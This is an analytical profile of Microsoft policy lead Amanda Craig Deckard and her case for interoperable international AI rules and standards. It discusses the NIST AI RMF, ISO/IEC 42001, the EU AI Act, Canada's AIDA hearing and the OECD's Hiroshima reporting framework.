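# Amanda Craig Deckard on international AI standards and compatible rules across countries

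## Amanda Craig Deckard and the main AI governance frameworks

Amanda Craig Deckard leads the public policy team in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which oversees the company's internal rules for AI. Much of her public work is about governments regulating the same technology in different ways, which may force a company that sells an AI system in ten countries to prove roughly the same thing ten times. She argues that countries' rules should be compatible enough to avoid this, and that shared technical standards should set out what good risk management means in practice. Microsoft would save money if governments agreed with her, so her argument needs to be checked against sources other than Microsoft.

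Amanda Craig Deckard published her earlier work as Amanda Craig, and several profiles still use that name. Microsoft's biography, *Amanda Craig Deckard*, lists her as Senior Director, while the World Economic Forum's profile, *Amanda Craig*, lists her as General Manager, Responsible AI Public Policy. Neither profile is dated, so it is unclear which title is current. She also sits on the Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Amanda Craig* page lists her as a business member of the group.

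She came to AI from cybersecurity. Before joining Microsoft, she worked on technology law and policy at Indiana University, the US State Department and Google. An early conference profile, InfoconDB's *Amanda Craig*, describes her as a Microsoft cybersecurity strategist who co-chaired a working group on "awareness and adoption" in a US Commerce Department process on disclosing software flaws. She later led Microsoft's global cybersecurity policy team. That team already covered AI, along with cloud computing and supply chains, according to INSA's *Amanda Craig*, a profile from an American intelligence and security association.

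### The cybersecurity precedent

The reasoning behind her AI work appears early, in the law article *Toward a Global Cybersecurity Standard of Care?*, which Scott Shackelford, Andrew Proia, Brenton Martell and Amanda N. Craig published in the *Texas International Law Journal* in 2015. The author note describes Craig as a Senior Cybersecurity Strategist at Microsoft with degrees from Oxford and Indiana, which matches Craig Deckard's biography. She was the last-named of the four authors, and there is no indication of which passages she wrote.

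Their subject was the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. President Obama ordered the framework in February 2013, after Congress had failed to agree on a law, and NIST released it a year later, using feedback from more than 3,000 security professionals. The framework was voluntary and contained no new technical requirements. A company could use it to work out which existing standards suited its risks, compare them with what it was already doing, and plan how to close the gap.

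The four co-authors thought courts might change that. American law often requires a company to take "reasonable" security measures without defining them. A company that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care is negligent. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand said that a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. In an invented example, using the framework would cost a power company $300,000 a year and remove a 5 per cent yearly chance of an attack costing $10 million. The expected yearly loss of $500,000 exceeds the burden, so a court could find the company negligent for doing nothing if an attack happened and the framework would have prevented the harm.

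Judges also sometimes treat industry guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, an approach that doesn't require the arithmetic. The paper's best example is *Shames-Yeakel v. Citizens Financial Bank*, in which a thief used a customer's online credentials to take $26,500 from her home equity credit line. The bank relied on single-factor identification, although federal banking regulators had said in a report that this was inadequate for high-risk transactions. The court refused to throw the claim out before trial. It held only that a jury could reasonably consider whether the bank had been negligent, but the report carried legal weight even though it endorsed no particular technology.

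The international step matters most for Craig Deckard's later work. Companies could match many of the framework's guidelines to standards already recognised worldwide, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Europeans could then present adopting the framework as compliance with international standards, without endorsing an American policy. Indian policy documents already referred to global best practice, which gave the framework's promoters a similar opportunity. According to the Texas International Law Journal article, technology companies had "significant incentives" to push governments towards global standards, because these would ease their worries about compliance and liability. Some had helped develop the framework and believed they already met it. Microsoft was among the companies that had publicly praised it.

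This was mostly forecast rather than evidence, since the framework was about a year old and the co-authors called their work an initial attempt. They also listed obstacles. People who sue over stolen data often fail to show the kind of injury required to bring a case in federal court, so judges seldom consider whether the defendant took reasonable care. Uncertainty about liability might deter companies from adopting a voluntary framework, or it might equally lead them to adopt it as a legal defense. The co-authors also cited a 2011 survey by the security company McAfee in which only a third of respondents found their home country's compliance rules very useful for protecting intellectual property. A company can follow a rule without being secure, and the same problem arises with AI certificates.

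### How a voluntary standard acquires force

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way to do, measure or describe something. The most important bodies here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish their AI standards jointly. A regulation, by contrast, is a binding rule from a public authority. Certification is an independent auditor's written confirmation that an organisation, product or service meets a standard.

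Regulatory interoperability means that the rules of different countries or sectors are consistent enough that work done to meet one set also counts towards another, even if the laws are not identical. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe it as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules", and they include cases where several countries build the same standard into their own law. One benefit they name is that companies would find it harder to shop around for the most lenient regulator, which is less obviously in industry's interest. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and two Microsoft employees sat on its advisory group.

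A standard is voluntary until someone, such as a legislature, attaches a consequence to it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach meets the requirement. Colorado's 2024 AI law took an approach similar to one in the 2015 article. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" against discrimination, as Faveri and colleagues note. As first passed, it also gave a defence to companies that discovered and fixed a violation while following NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

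Governments can enforce standards more quickly as buyers. In 2014 Britain made a set of basic security controls called Cyber Essentials a condition of bidding for some public contracts, so suppliers could ignore the controls only by giving up that work. Private contracts can also make a standard binding. If a hospital writes an AI standard into its contract with a software supplier, the supplier must follow the standard or be in breach, whether or not national law requires it.

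Business groups like all three routes. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce recommends that governments cite market-driven standards in law, or accept conformity with one as enough to meet a legal requirement. It concedes that a standard cannot extend a regulation or replace government, and that some participants use the drafting process to advance their own policy or trade interests. These concessions are in tension with the recommendation, because a regulator that accepts a standard as sufficient lets whoever drafted it make part of the decision.

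The OECD's AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, are broader than the standards. They call for AI that respects human rights and fairness, is transparent, robust and secure, and has someone accountable for it. They also call for governments to build policy environments that work across borders. The Chamber counts the OECD's 38 members, the European Union and nine other countries as adherents. The principles give countries a shared vocabulary but no test that a company could pass or fail. The OECD also runs the questionnaire through which companies report on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI.

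### The four functions of the AI RMF

In 2023, NIST followed its cybersecurity framework with a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, who is responsible for what, and who can stop a product. Under Map, the organisation establishes what a particular system is for, where people will use it and whom it could hurt. Under Measure, it uses tests and other evidence to assess those possible harms. Under Manage, it ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. The order is flexible, so a team may return to mapping after a bad test result, and governing continues throughout.

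Microsoft (2024) described its own practice under these headings in comments to NIST. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, signed the comments, which give the company's position rather than Craig Deckard's own words. Under govern, Microsoft listed restrictions on who may use its facial recognition technology. Under map, it listed an impact assessment at the start of development and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find failures. It based its measurements on the mapping. For Bing Chat, the company's search chatbot, staff had developed metrics for jailbreaks, harmful content and answers unsupported by the source material, and they reran the tests whenever the product changed. Under manage, Microsoft listed interfaces that encourage users to check answers and procedures for handling incidents.

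The AI RMF sets no pass mark. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, so two companies could follow all four functions carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same product. That flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt in many countries, but it also limits what a company proves by announcing that it follows the AI RMF.

### What happens inside ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, covers many of the same topics but adds a standard for an AI management system, which an outsider can inspect. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI.

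The organisation first decides which departments, products and activities the system covers. Next, it assesses risk by estimating how likely and how serious each problem would be and comparing the result with criteria it has chosen. In a separate impact assessment, it considers what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and society. It then chooses controls, which are specific measures against those risks, such as checks on data quality or a rule for recording incidents. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls. The organisation does not have to use them all, but it must record which it has chosen and justify any it has left out.

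Internal auditors then check whether staff follow the documented procedures, and senior managers review the results. An organisation that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body, because ISO does not issue certificates. The outside auditors first read the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the system works in practice. Certificates normally last three years, with lighter audits during that period.

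A certificate is evidence that an organisation had a working process within the stated scope when the auditors looked, but it is weak evidence about any one model. The auditors do not have to run the model, look for dangerous abilities or repeat the company's tests, and the scope may leave out the product that a customer cares about. A company can also run an orderly process and knowingly accept a risk that others would refuse. Adding a model test to the audit would not have been simple. Microsoft told NIST in 2024 that there were no widely recognised methods for showing that AI measurements captured what they were meant to capture. The certificate is still useful to a buyer who wants to know that a supplier records incidents and assigns responsibility. But several AI developers now advertise certificates of this kind, and a reader could easily mistake them for safety ratings.

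### One mortgage system under three frameworks

Suppose a bank with customers in the United States and the European Union has built a system that scores mortgage applications and recommends approval or refusal. Before using it, staff write down its purpose and the ways it could harm applicants, such as refusing creditworthy people or treating some groups worse than others. They test it on past applications, find that it underrates self-employed applicants, and correct the fault. They also decide that a loan officer must review every refusal. A senior manager signs the decision to launch, and the bank sets up monthly checks.

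In the EU, this work falls under Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The bank is the provider because it built the system and will use it under its own name.

To avoid starting from scratch three times, its compliance staff would use a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. NIST publishes several, including one between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. A small crosswalk for the mortgage system might look like this.

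| The bank's work | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and possible harm to applicants | Map | Impact assessment | Analysis of known and foreseeable risks |
| Error rates, overall and by group | Measure | Controls on testing and validation | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Corrections and the decision to launch | Manage | Risk treatment | Measures to reduce risk; judgment that the remainder is acceptable |
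| Monthly checks after launch | Manage | Controls on operation and monitoring | Review of risks that appear in use |
| Named managers and sign-off | Govern | Leadership and assigned roles | Little direct equivalent; other articles apply |

The description of the system, the list of harms, the test records and the account of the self-employed problem can go into all three files with light editing. This saves the kind of work Craig Deckard has in mind when she asks for compatible rules.

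The table also makes the frameworks look more alike than they are, because two entries in the same row may differ in substance. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes a lawsuit or a bad quarter. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, and Article 9 requires the provider to consider health, safety and fundamental rights. A risk register that ranks unfair refusals by their cost to the bank would therefore need more work to meet the Act, although the ISO impact assessment supplies some of it. The launch decision does not transfer well either, because the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 let the bank set its own tolerance for risk. Under Article 9, the bank has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the Act's aims, and a regulator can disagree.

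Test results may be the hardest to reuse in another country. American mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, so the bank can compare approval rates across those groups. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnic origin, and the AI Act permits it for correcting bias only under strict conditions. A fairness test that may be routine in Ohio could therefore raise legal problems in France. A good result on Ohio borrowers also wouldn't show much about French borrowers, who have different credit histories and kinds of employment. The bank can reuse the test design, but it needs new data and probably legal advice.

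An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not close these gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so certification creates no presumption that the bank complies with Article 9. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for that purpose, but they are behind schedule. Beyond Article 9, the bank must still meet the Act's requirements for technical documentation, data controls and human oversight, and complete a formal conformity assessment before launch.

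If the bank buys the system, the duties change again. The supplier becomes the provider and takes on the Article 9 duty, while the bank, as deployer, has to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assess its effects on applicants' fundamental rights. The bank needs to know how the supplier trained the model, and the supplier needs to know who applies for the bank's mortgages and what its loan officers do with a score. A crosswalk matches requirements to one another but does not determine which company must meet them. Craig Deckard addressed that question at a European data protection congress in 2025, in a session that IAPP's *Amanda Craig Deckard* page lists as "AI High-risk Value Chain: Who is Responsible for What?"

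## 2024: Canada's AI bill and the case for matching other countries' rules

In February 2024, Craig Deckard asked a committee of Canada's parliament to narrow a national AI bill and bring it closer to the rules of Canada's trading partners. The committee questioned her and witnesses from three other companies about the bill for about two hours.

### What AIDA would have required

The government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Much of it concerned privacy, but Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a law for AI in the private sector. Its main duties were for "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that its measures worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system. KYE Protocol's *AIDA*, a summary of the bill, also lists duties to keep records and to notify the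 minister of serious harm. DataGuidance described the main duties as "relatively high-level", partly because the government planned to add the details later by regulation. The bill also left the definition of "high-impact" to regulation, so a company could not tell from the bill whether the law would apply to it.

In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to answer that complaint. They listed seven classes of high-impact use:

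- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service, at what cost and in what order
- biometric identification, and the use of biometrics to assess behaviour or state of mind
- moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

The cabinet could change the list after weighing how severe and widespread the harm might be and whether other laws already dealt with it. The amendments would also set separate duties for general-purpose systems. *Key features and implications of ISED's sweeping amendments* (Fekete, Ip and Kardash, 2023), a note from the law firm Osler, called the amendments a "wholesale change" to the bill.

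Compatibility with other countries' rules was already one of the government's aims. In its guide to the amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) adopted a definition of an AI system close to the OECD's. It also said the duties would begin only when a company put a system on the market or into use, as under the EU's AI Act. The dispute at the hearing was therefore about whether the government had aligned its rules closely enough, and with whom.

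### Her testimony

Craig Deckard told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that she supported legislation but thought this bill applied its requirements "too broadly", according to the official transcript, *Evidence* (2024). She asked the committee to define high-impact AI more narrowly, scale the duties to the level of risk, and rethink enforcement, including the criminal penalties. She said these changes would make Canada's approach interoperable with those of the EU, the UK and the US. Microsoft had been more positive about AIDA in its publication on AI in Canada, calling it "a crucial step in responsible regulation".

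For example, she said, AIDA would apply the same rules to AI that decides whether to approve a mortgage and AI that plans delivery routes. A restaurant chain using AI to manage inventory and reduce food waste would face the same requirements as a company using facial recognition. Businesses would then spend money on assessments and outside audits of fairly harmless software, leaving less for systems that could hurt someone.

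Some of the examples are weak. Mortgage approval fits the class on services and facial recognition fits the class on biometrics, but none of the seven classes obviously covers delivery routes or restaurant stock. Craig Deckard explained the link after Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, described a seafood company in his district that used AI to tell surf clams from scallops. She said that by low-risk systems she had meant what the bill called general-purpose systems, a category broad enough to include much ordinary technology. That may be right, but a program that only plans delivery routes is an odd example of a general-purpose system.

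Her complaint about the classes themselves was better supported. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services asked whether autocorrect would become high-impact when a police officer used it to fill out a traffic ticket. John Weigelt, Craig Deckard's colleague at Microsoft, described an insurer that let AI handle only the simplest tenth of its claims. Before the hearing, the lawyer Barry Sookman had made a similar objection in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* (2023), pointing out that a system in one of the initial classes would count as high-impact whether or not it posed a risk of harm. The government answered that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". This would have helped, but a company with such a use would still have been regulated and would have had to work out how much mitigation was enough.

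Asked where she would draw the line, Craig Deckard described the three categories of "sensitive use" that Microsoft applies internally. One covers systems that affect a person's opportunities or legal status, for example in education or employment. Another covers physical or psychological safety, including critical infrastructure and systems that vulnerable people might use. The last covers human rights. She acknowledged that some of AIDA's classes reflected similar concerns.

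As she described them, Microsoft's categories had no minimum level of harm either. The category "any system that has an impact on human rights" could cover as much as several of the government's classes combined. A broad category does less damage inside a company, where it can simply prompt a closer review, than in a law that carries fines. Rachel Curran of Meta and Jeanette Patell of Google wanted the bill to include a threshold of material harm. Craig Deckard put more weight on clear triggers and a controlled process for adding new uses. When Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked her about disinformation, she said it could fit Microsoft's categories as psychological harm or an effect on human rights. Her answer gave some support to the government's class on online content, which Meta wanted removed from the bill.

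### Interoperable with which laws?

Perkins asked the panel how Canada could be interoperable with countries that had no AI legislation. Curran answered that the original bill left so much to regulation that Canada could have followed international discussions as they developed. The amendments would commit Canada to answers before the G7 and the OECD had finished their discussions.

Foster had a different solution. She said the "best shortcut" was to rely on the work of international standards bodies and refer to it in law "instead of creating bespoke Canadian regulations". Perkins asked whether it was too early for that. Foster replied that Parliament could create the framework now and refer to the standards as they appeared. She expected several within months.

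Craig Deckard later became known for a position close to Foster's proposal, but she did not make that proposal at this hearing. She argued for matching the scope and penalties of other countries' rules. She did not mention ISO/IEC 42001, which was less than two months old, or suggest that technical standards should supply the details of AIDA's duties. The closest she came was favouring a G7 code of conduct over Canada's own voluntary code. Her spoken evidence may not have been her whole case, since she offered the committee a written submission. Near the end, another member noticed that she wanted to add something, but time had run out.

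Perkins was largely right about the state of the law. EU negotiators had agreed on a text in December 2023, but according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Governing AI à l'Européenne!*, two committees of the European Parliament approved it only on 13 February, six days after the hearing. The United States had no comprehensive AI statute. Foster herself described the approaches of the US, the UK, Japan and Australia as decentralised and "very different" from Canada's. Craig Deckard had told the committee that Canada was out of step with the US, the EU, the UK and Japan, but those four also differed from one another, so Canada could not have matched them all.

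### Did Canada go further than the EU?

The EU's act was the most useful comparison because it at least had a detailed text. Craig Deckard cited a comparison by Osler that she said listed 11 examples of AIDA going further than the EU. She offered to send it to the committee but did not go through the examples. Curran said, "I think Amanda is being very diplomatic," and told members that AIDA went well beyond the strictest proposal anywhere. ITBusiness.ca described the moment as "like a mask dropped".

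The Canadian AI company Cohere, which would have had to comply with the law, also told the committee that AIDA's high-impact category was "materially broader" than the EU's high-risk one, and Sookman agreed that the list was broader. But the EU's act was stricter in other ways. According to DataGuidance, it had more rigorous rules on data governance. It also banned some uses of AI outright and applied to public authorities, while AIDA left out the government's own use of AI. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in its *10 Key Takeaways*, called AIDA's scope the narrower of the two. Nobody at the hearing counted the points on which the EU went further, so the eleven points on which Canada did so do not show that its bill was stricter overall.

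The witnesses made a clearer mistake about fines. Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked whether they knew of any other AI legislation with a penalty like that in AIDA's proposed section 40, which was up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. Foster said she was not aware of any jurisdiction with "such stringent fines or penalties", and the others also knew of none. Yet the EU text agreed two months earlier allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for using AI in prohibited ways. For breaches of most other duties, the EU's maximum was €15 million or 3 per cent. AIDA had a similar structure, with maximums of 3 per cent for breaches of ordinary duties and 5 per cent for more serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm.

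Craig Deckard's answer is better supported than Foster's. She said no, "especially for the criminal provisions", and AIDA did differ from the EU's act on those. A Canadian company would have faced prosecution and a criminal conviction, whereas the EU's act relies on administrative fines. Dropping the criminal provisions would have brought Canada's bill closer to the EU's act, but cutting the maximum fine would have moved it further away.

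### Whether matching lowers protection

Garon asked why elected legislators, whose job is to protect the public, should define high risk the way industry does. Foster conceded that it was "perfectly legitimate" for them to take a different view, but she was concerned that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars and that start-ups might also have to pay for an outside audit. Those costs are a reason for legislators to define high risk carefully, but they don't give companies a better claim to write the definition.

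Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party asked whether the public could trust the companies in the meantime. As he saw it, Parliament could accept a somewhat vague bill or leave the industry without a law for perhaps five years. He listed penalties the companies had paid elsewhere, including Microsoft's $20 million settlement with American regulators over children's privacy, and asked whether Canadian children's privacy had been violated in the same way. Craig Deckard did not have the information and offered to follow up. On the broader question, she said Parliament could still pass the bill quickly if it amended the parts on high-impact and lower-risk systems.

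Masse also asked about Canada's planned 3 per cent tax on digital services. All four companies preferred an international solution, and Craig Deckard supported the "internationally harmonized approach" under discussion at the OECD. Masse replied that the OECD could take another decade. A company may sincerely prefer one common rule to many national ones, but it also benefits each year the common rule is delayed.

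Craig Deckard answered the worry about protection by arguing that going further than the EU would not necessarily make Canadians safer, because companies would spread their limited money and staff over too many systems. This is convincing for restaurant inventory but less so for the ranking of social media posts, which the government included because of its possible effects on children and marginalised groups. Whether an extra duty is worthwhile there depends on how much harm it would prevent and what else companies would do with the money, but the witnesses offered evidence only about cost.

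Alignment with Europe could also have meant adding duties. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic, argued in *Planned Obsolescence* that Canada should follow the EU by making AIDA more prescriptive. OpenMedia proposed amendments to the bill's worst shortcomings in its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, but had little hope that Parliament could fix the bill. Some of Craig Deckard's proposals had support outside industry. For example, AIGS Canada, an AI safety group, asked for four tiers of risk in *AIGS submits comprehensive Bill C-27 recommendations*. But at the hearing, Craig Deckard used the EU's act only as a reason to remove or narrow duties. Curran said outright that Canada should "at the very least not exceed" the EU's benchmark.

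### What became of the bill

AIDA never became law because all of Bill C-27 lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, according to KYE Protocol. Its failure is therefore not evidence that the committee accepted the companies' criticisms. In June 2026 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology was again hearing evidence on how Canada should regulate AI, and Masse's guess of five years without a law had begun to look reasonable. One witness suggested borrowing from American state laws, since AI companies already had to comply with them in their main market.

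### Microsoft's 2024 book and the aviation model

Three months after the hearing, Microsoft set out a fuller account of how national rules might fit together in its book *Global Governance* (2024). The book grew out of a workshop at Microsoft's headquarters with experts on international institutions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Natasha Crampton signed the foreword. Microsoft thanks eight outside contributors in the acknowledgements but does not credit Craig Deckard there, in the foreword or in the opening chapter, so the book is evidence of the company's position rather than hers.

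Microsoft wants international governance to achieve three outcomes. Governments should jointly manage the gravest risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. They should make their domestic rules compatible with one another. And people in all countries should have access to AI and its benefits.

For interoperability, it recommends that governments start with shared principles and codes of conduct, then agree on standards and on the documents that companies should produce as evidence, and keep revising all of these as they learn. Its main argument is that governments will find it harder to reconcile finished laws than to use common reference points from the beginning. The US and the EU, for example, had similar concerns but chose training thresholds that differed by a factor of ten. The US required reports from developers who used more than 10^26 floating-point operations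 (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model, while the EU presumed that a model trained with more than 10^25 posed systemic risk.

Civil aviation is the book's most developed example of common standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body with 193 member states, writes the standards through a procedure that the aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain in their chapter. ICAO's governing council refers a safety problem to a technical commission, whose expert panels research it and draft a standard. The council adopts the draft by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect about four months later unless a majority of member states object. Each country then writes the standard into its own law. A country can notify ICAO that it will deviate from the standard, but other countries may eventually refuse to approve its airlines.

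ICAO audits countries but cannot punish them, so its members do. In May 2021 the American regulator found that Mexico fell short of ICAO standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding services to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Countries that trust each other's regulators can also save work. For example, the US and the EU accept many of each other's safety approvals.

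Microsoft proposes something similar for the most capable AI models. A network of government AI safety institutes would write the standards, a developer's home government would check compliance, and other governments would recognise its approval. Companies that rent out computing power for training would need a licence and would have to verify that their customers had approval. Microsoft is one of those companies, so the plan would add to its obligations but also give it a role in policing its competitors.

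Aviation regulators have an advantage over AI regulators because they mostly know how to test what they regulate. Microsoft concedes in the book, much as it did to NIST, that the science of evaluating AI is "unsettled". When Microsoft released an updated edition in September 2024, Smith and Crampton (2024) reported in *Global governance* that experts had urged a stronger focus on areas where policy had got ahead of the science. A government has little reason to accept another's approval if neither can be sure what the tests measure. The incentives to comply are also weaker for AI. A country that ignores ICAO can lose air routes, whereas Microsoft's plan for interoperability relies heavily on a voluntary code and companies' reports about how they follow it.

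The aviation model also fits poorly with the companies' case in Ottawa. The 1944 treaty that created ICAO requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards, but it lets countries set stricter rules for their own industry. Some also impose extra conditions on foreign airlines, as the United States does with its security screening. Under that model, Canada could have adopted a common set of AI duties and kept its additional rules on content ranking, at some cost to companies. Heffernan and Schwartz do warn, however, that if ICAO's compromise on aircraft emissions collapses and members return to separate schemes, the damage could spread to its authority over safety.

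## 2025: Common reporting and standard tests

The voluntary code in Microsoft's plan came from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Its leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at a summit in Japan in May 2023, and by December their ministers had agreed on a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Craig Deckard had told the Canadian committee that she preferred this code to Canada's own. In 2025 she addressed two problems that the code had not solved. Companies had no common way to show that they followed it, and the tests they relied on were often poor.

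### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The code lists 11 actions. Six concern risk management, according to *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. These include testing systems before and after release, watching for misuse and labelling AI-generated content. Two more involve telling the public and other organisations what a system can do and what has gone wrong. The last three cover safety research, using AI on global problems, and helping to develop and adopt international technical standards. CSIS expected the code to gain force the way voluntary standards do, through contracts, court cases and regulation.

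None of this required a company to show that it followed the code. At the G7's request, the OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it in summer 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*). The OECD launched the finished version, the Hiroshima reporting framework, on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised to complete it. The OECD (2025) said companies would, for the first time, be able to provide "comparable information" on how they managed AI risk.

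The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about AI systems
- governance inside the organisation, including how it handles incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety and social risks
- benefits to people and the wider world

Microsoft was among the first to file a report. The practices it described to NIST in 2024 are examples of what belongs under these headings. Its impact assessments and red teaming fit the section on identifying risks, and its incident procedures fit the one on governance. Companies answer in their own words and at any length, and they can describe a single model or the whole organisation. A company can therefore report that it attacks its own systems to find failures without reporting how often the attacks succeed.

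Craig Deckard endorsed the framework in September 2025, in a press release that the OECD (2025) issued with its analysis of the first reports. She said it could be valuable "by streamlining the reporting process" and might later help organisations agree on what they should report. Two months earlier, in the last episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* podcast, she had been more tentative. She said the effort was "really just in its first round" and that it was still unclear what information the public, policymakers and other companies would find useful. Streamlining saves a company work only if governments accept the report in place of their own forms, and a voluntary questionnaire doesn't oblige them to.

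### What the first reports showed

The OECD counts 25 reports in the first round, which Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed for it in *How are AI developers managing risks?* They found that many companies were using more sophisticated tests, including AI tools that help staff examine a model's behaviour. Larger technology companies tended to be further ahead, particularly on risks to society as a whole. Few companies outside that group had adopted watermarks or similar ways of marking AI-generated content.

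In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study published in January, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025. They also received 110 responses to a survey of people working on AI and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. They found that filling in the questionnaire helped companies spot gaps in their own policies and settle who was responsible for what, and that a business choosing a supplier could use the answers to ask better questions.

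The reports were much less useful for comparison, which was their intended purpose. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers. Many questions asked only whether an organisation did something, and the answers rarely included error rates or test scores. Most organisations also didn't distinguish their current practices from their plans. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail and referred readers to documents on their own websites, which the companies could change later.

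Bogen and colleagues recommended minimum expectations for answers, more numbers, different guidance for developers and deployers, and a clear statement of which parts an independent auditor had checked. Companies may not want all of this, because a report that allows close comparison can show that a company is behind its rivals. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and heard objections to a proposal to score the reports. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report.

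The OECD (2026) launched Version 2.0 in Paris in May 2026. It shortened the process, improved the online form and invited reports from smaller firms and from companies that use AI without developing large models. More than 50 companies had promised to take part, about twice the number of first-round reports. These changes respond to the complaint that the original was too much work for small firms and didn't seem meant for them. They do less to improve verification, since the OECD announced no requirement for outside audits or numerical results. A shorter questionnaire could also make vague answers more common. The OECD planned to include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review, which should show whether the answers have become easier to compare.

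The framework is also open only to organisations based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments), or a country that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions.

### Looking for a model in other fields

A company's report that it tested its system is of little use if the test was bad. Microsoft had already begun looking at how other industries dealt with this. Its 2024 book on global governance compared international institutions, and people at roundtables on the book kept asking why it left out medicines and cybersecurity. In December 2024, the Office of Responsible AI gathered independent experts from eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft published their case studies in June 2025, along with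 *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, a blog post that Craig Deckard co-wrote. She also appeared in the first and last episodes of the podcast.

She had hoped that one of the fields would supply a model to copy, at least for a while. The day after the workshop, her team started by asking which field to copy, and nobody had an answer. "None of them are applying perfectly," she said in the opening episode of *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Instead, she took from the study three questions to ask about any system of testing.

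Industries differ in what their tests are for, how much testing happens before and after release, and how rigid the rules are. A drug company needs trial results to get permission to sell a medicine, whereas a bank's stress test may serve mainly to show where the bank is weak. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicines and medical devices have strict tests before release, which give strong assurance but cost a lot and adapt slowly. Cybersecurity and banking depend more on changing conditions outside the system being tested, so their rules leave more room for adjustment.

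The contrast between medicines and cybersecurity surprised Craig Deckard most. Drug regulators focus mostly on trials before a medicine goes on sale. They may also require studies afterwards, but companies do not always carry them out. The experts told her this was because the incentives centre on getting into the market and regulators have too few staff to pursue everything. In cybersecurity, much of the work comes after release. Outside researchers look for flaws in products and report them privately to the company that can fix them, and some companies pay a reward called a bug bounty. Craig Deckard, who knew this practice from her cybersecurity work, suggested that it may have developed because software companies faced less pressure to test before release.

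She concluded that AI needs testing both before and after release, but that money and staff are limited, so governments will favour one stage even if they don't mean to. That seems right, although the comparison leaves out how easily each industry can correct a mistake. A software company can send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a drug company can't undo a dose that a patient has already taken. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is closer to the software company because it can change the model after release. If it lets anyone download the model, it can't recall the copies, so testing before release matters more.

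### Testing in context

Her best argument for testing AI where people use it came from nanotechnology. Nanoparticles are extremely small particles that manufacturers put into chemicals, electronics, medicines and building materials. In her account of Jennifer Dionne's case study, the danger depends heavily on how the particles reach people and what the product is for, so a general study of the particle leaves out much of the risk.

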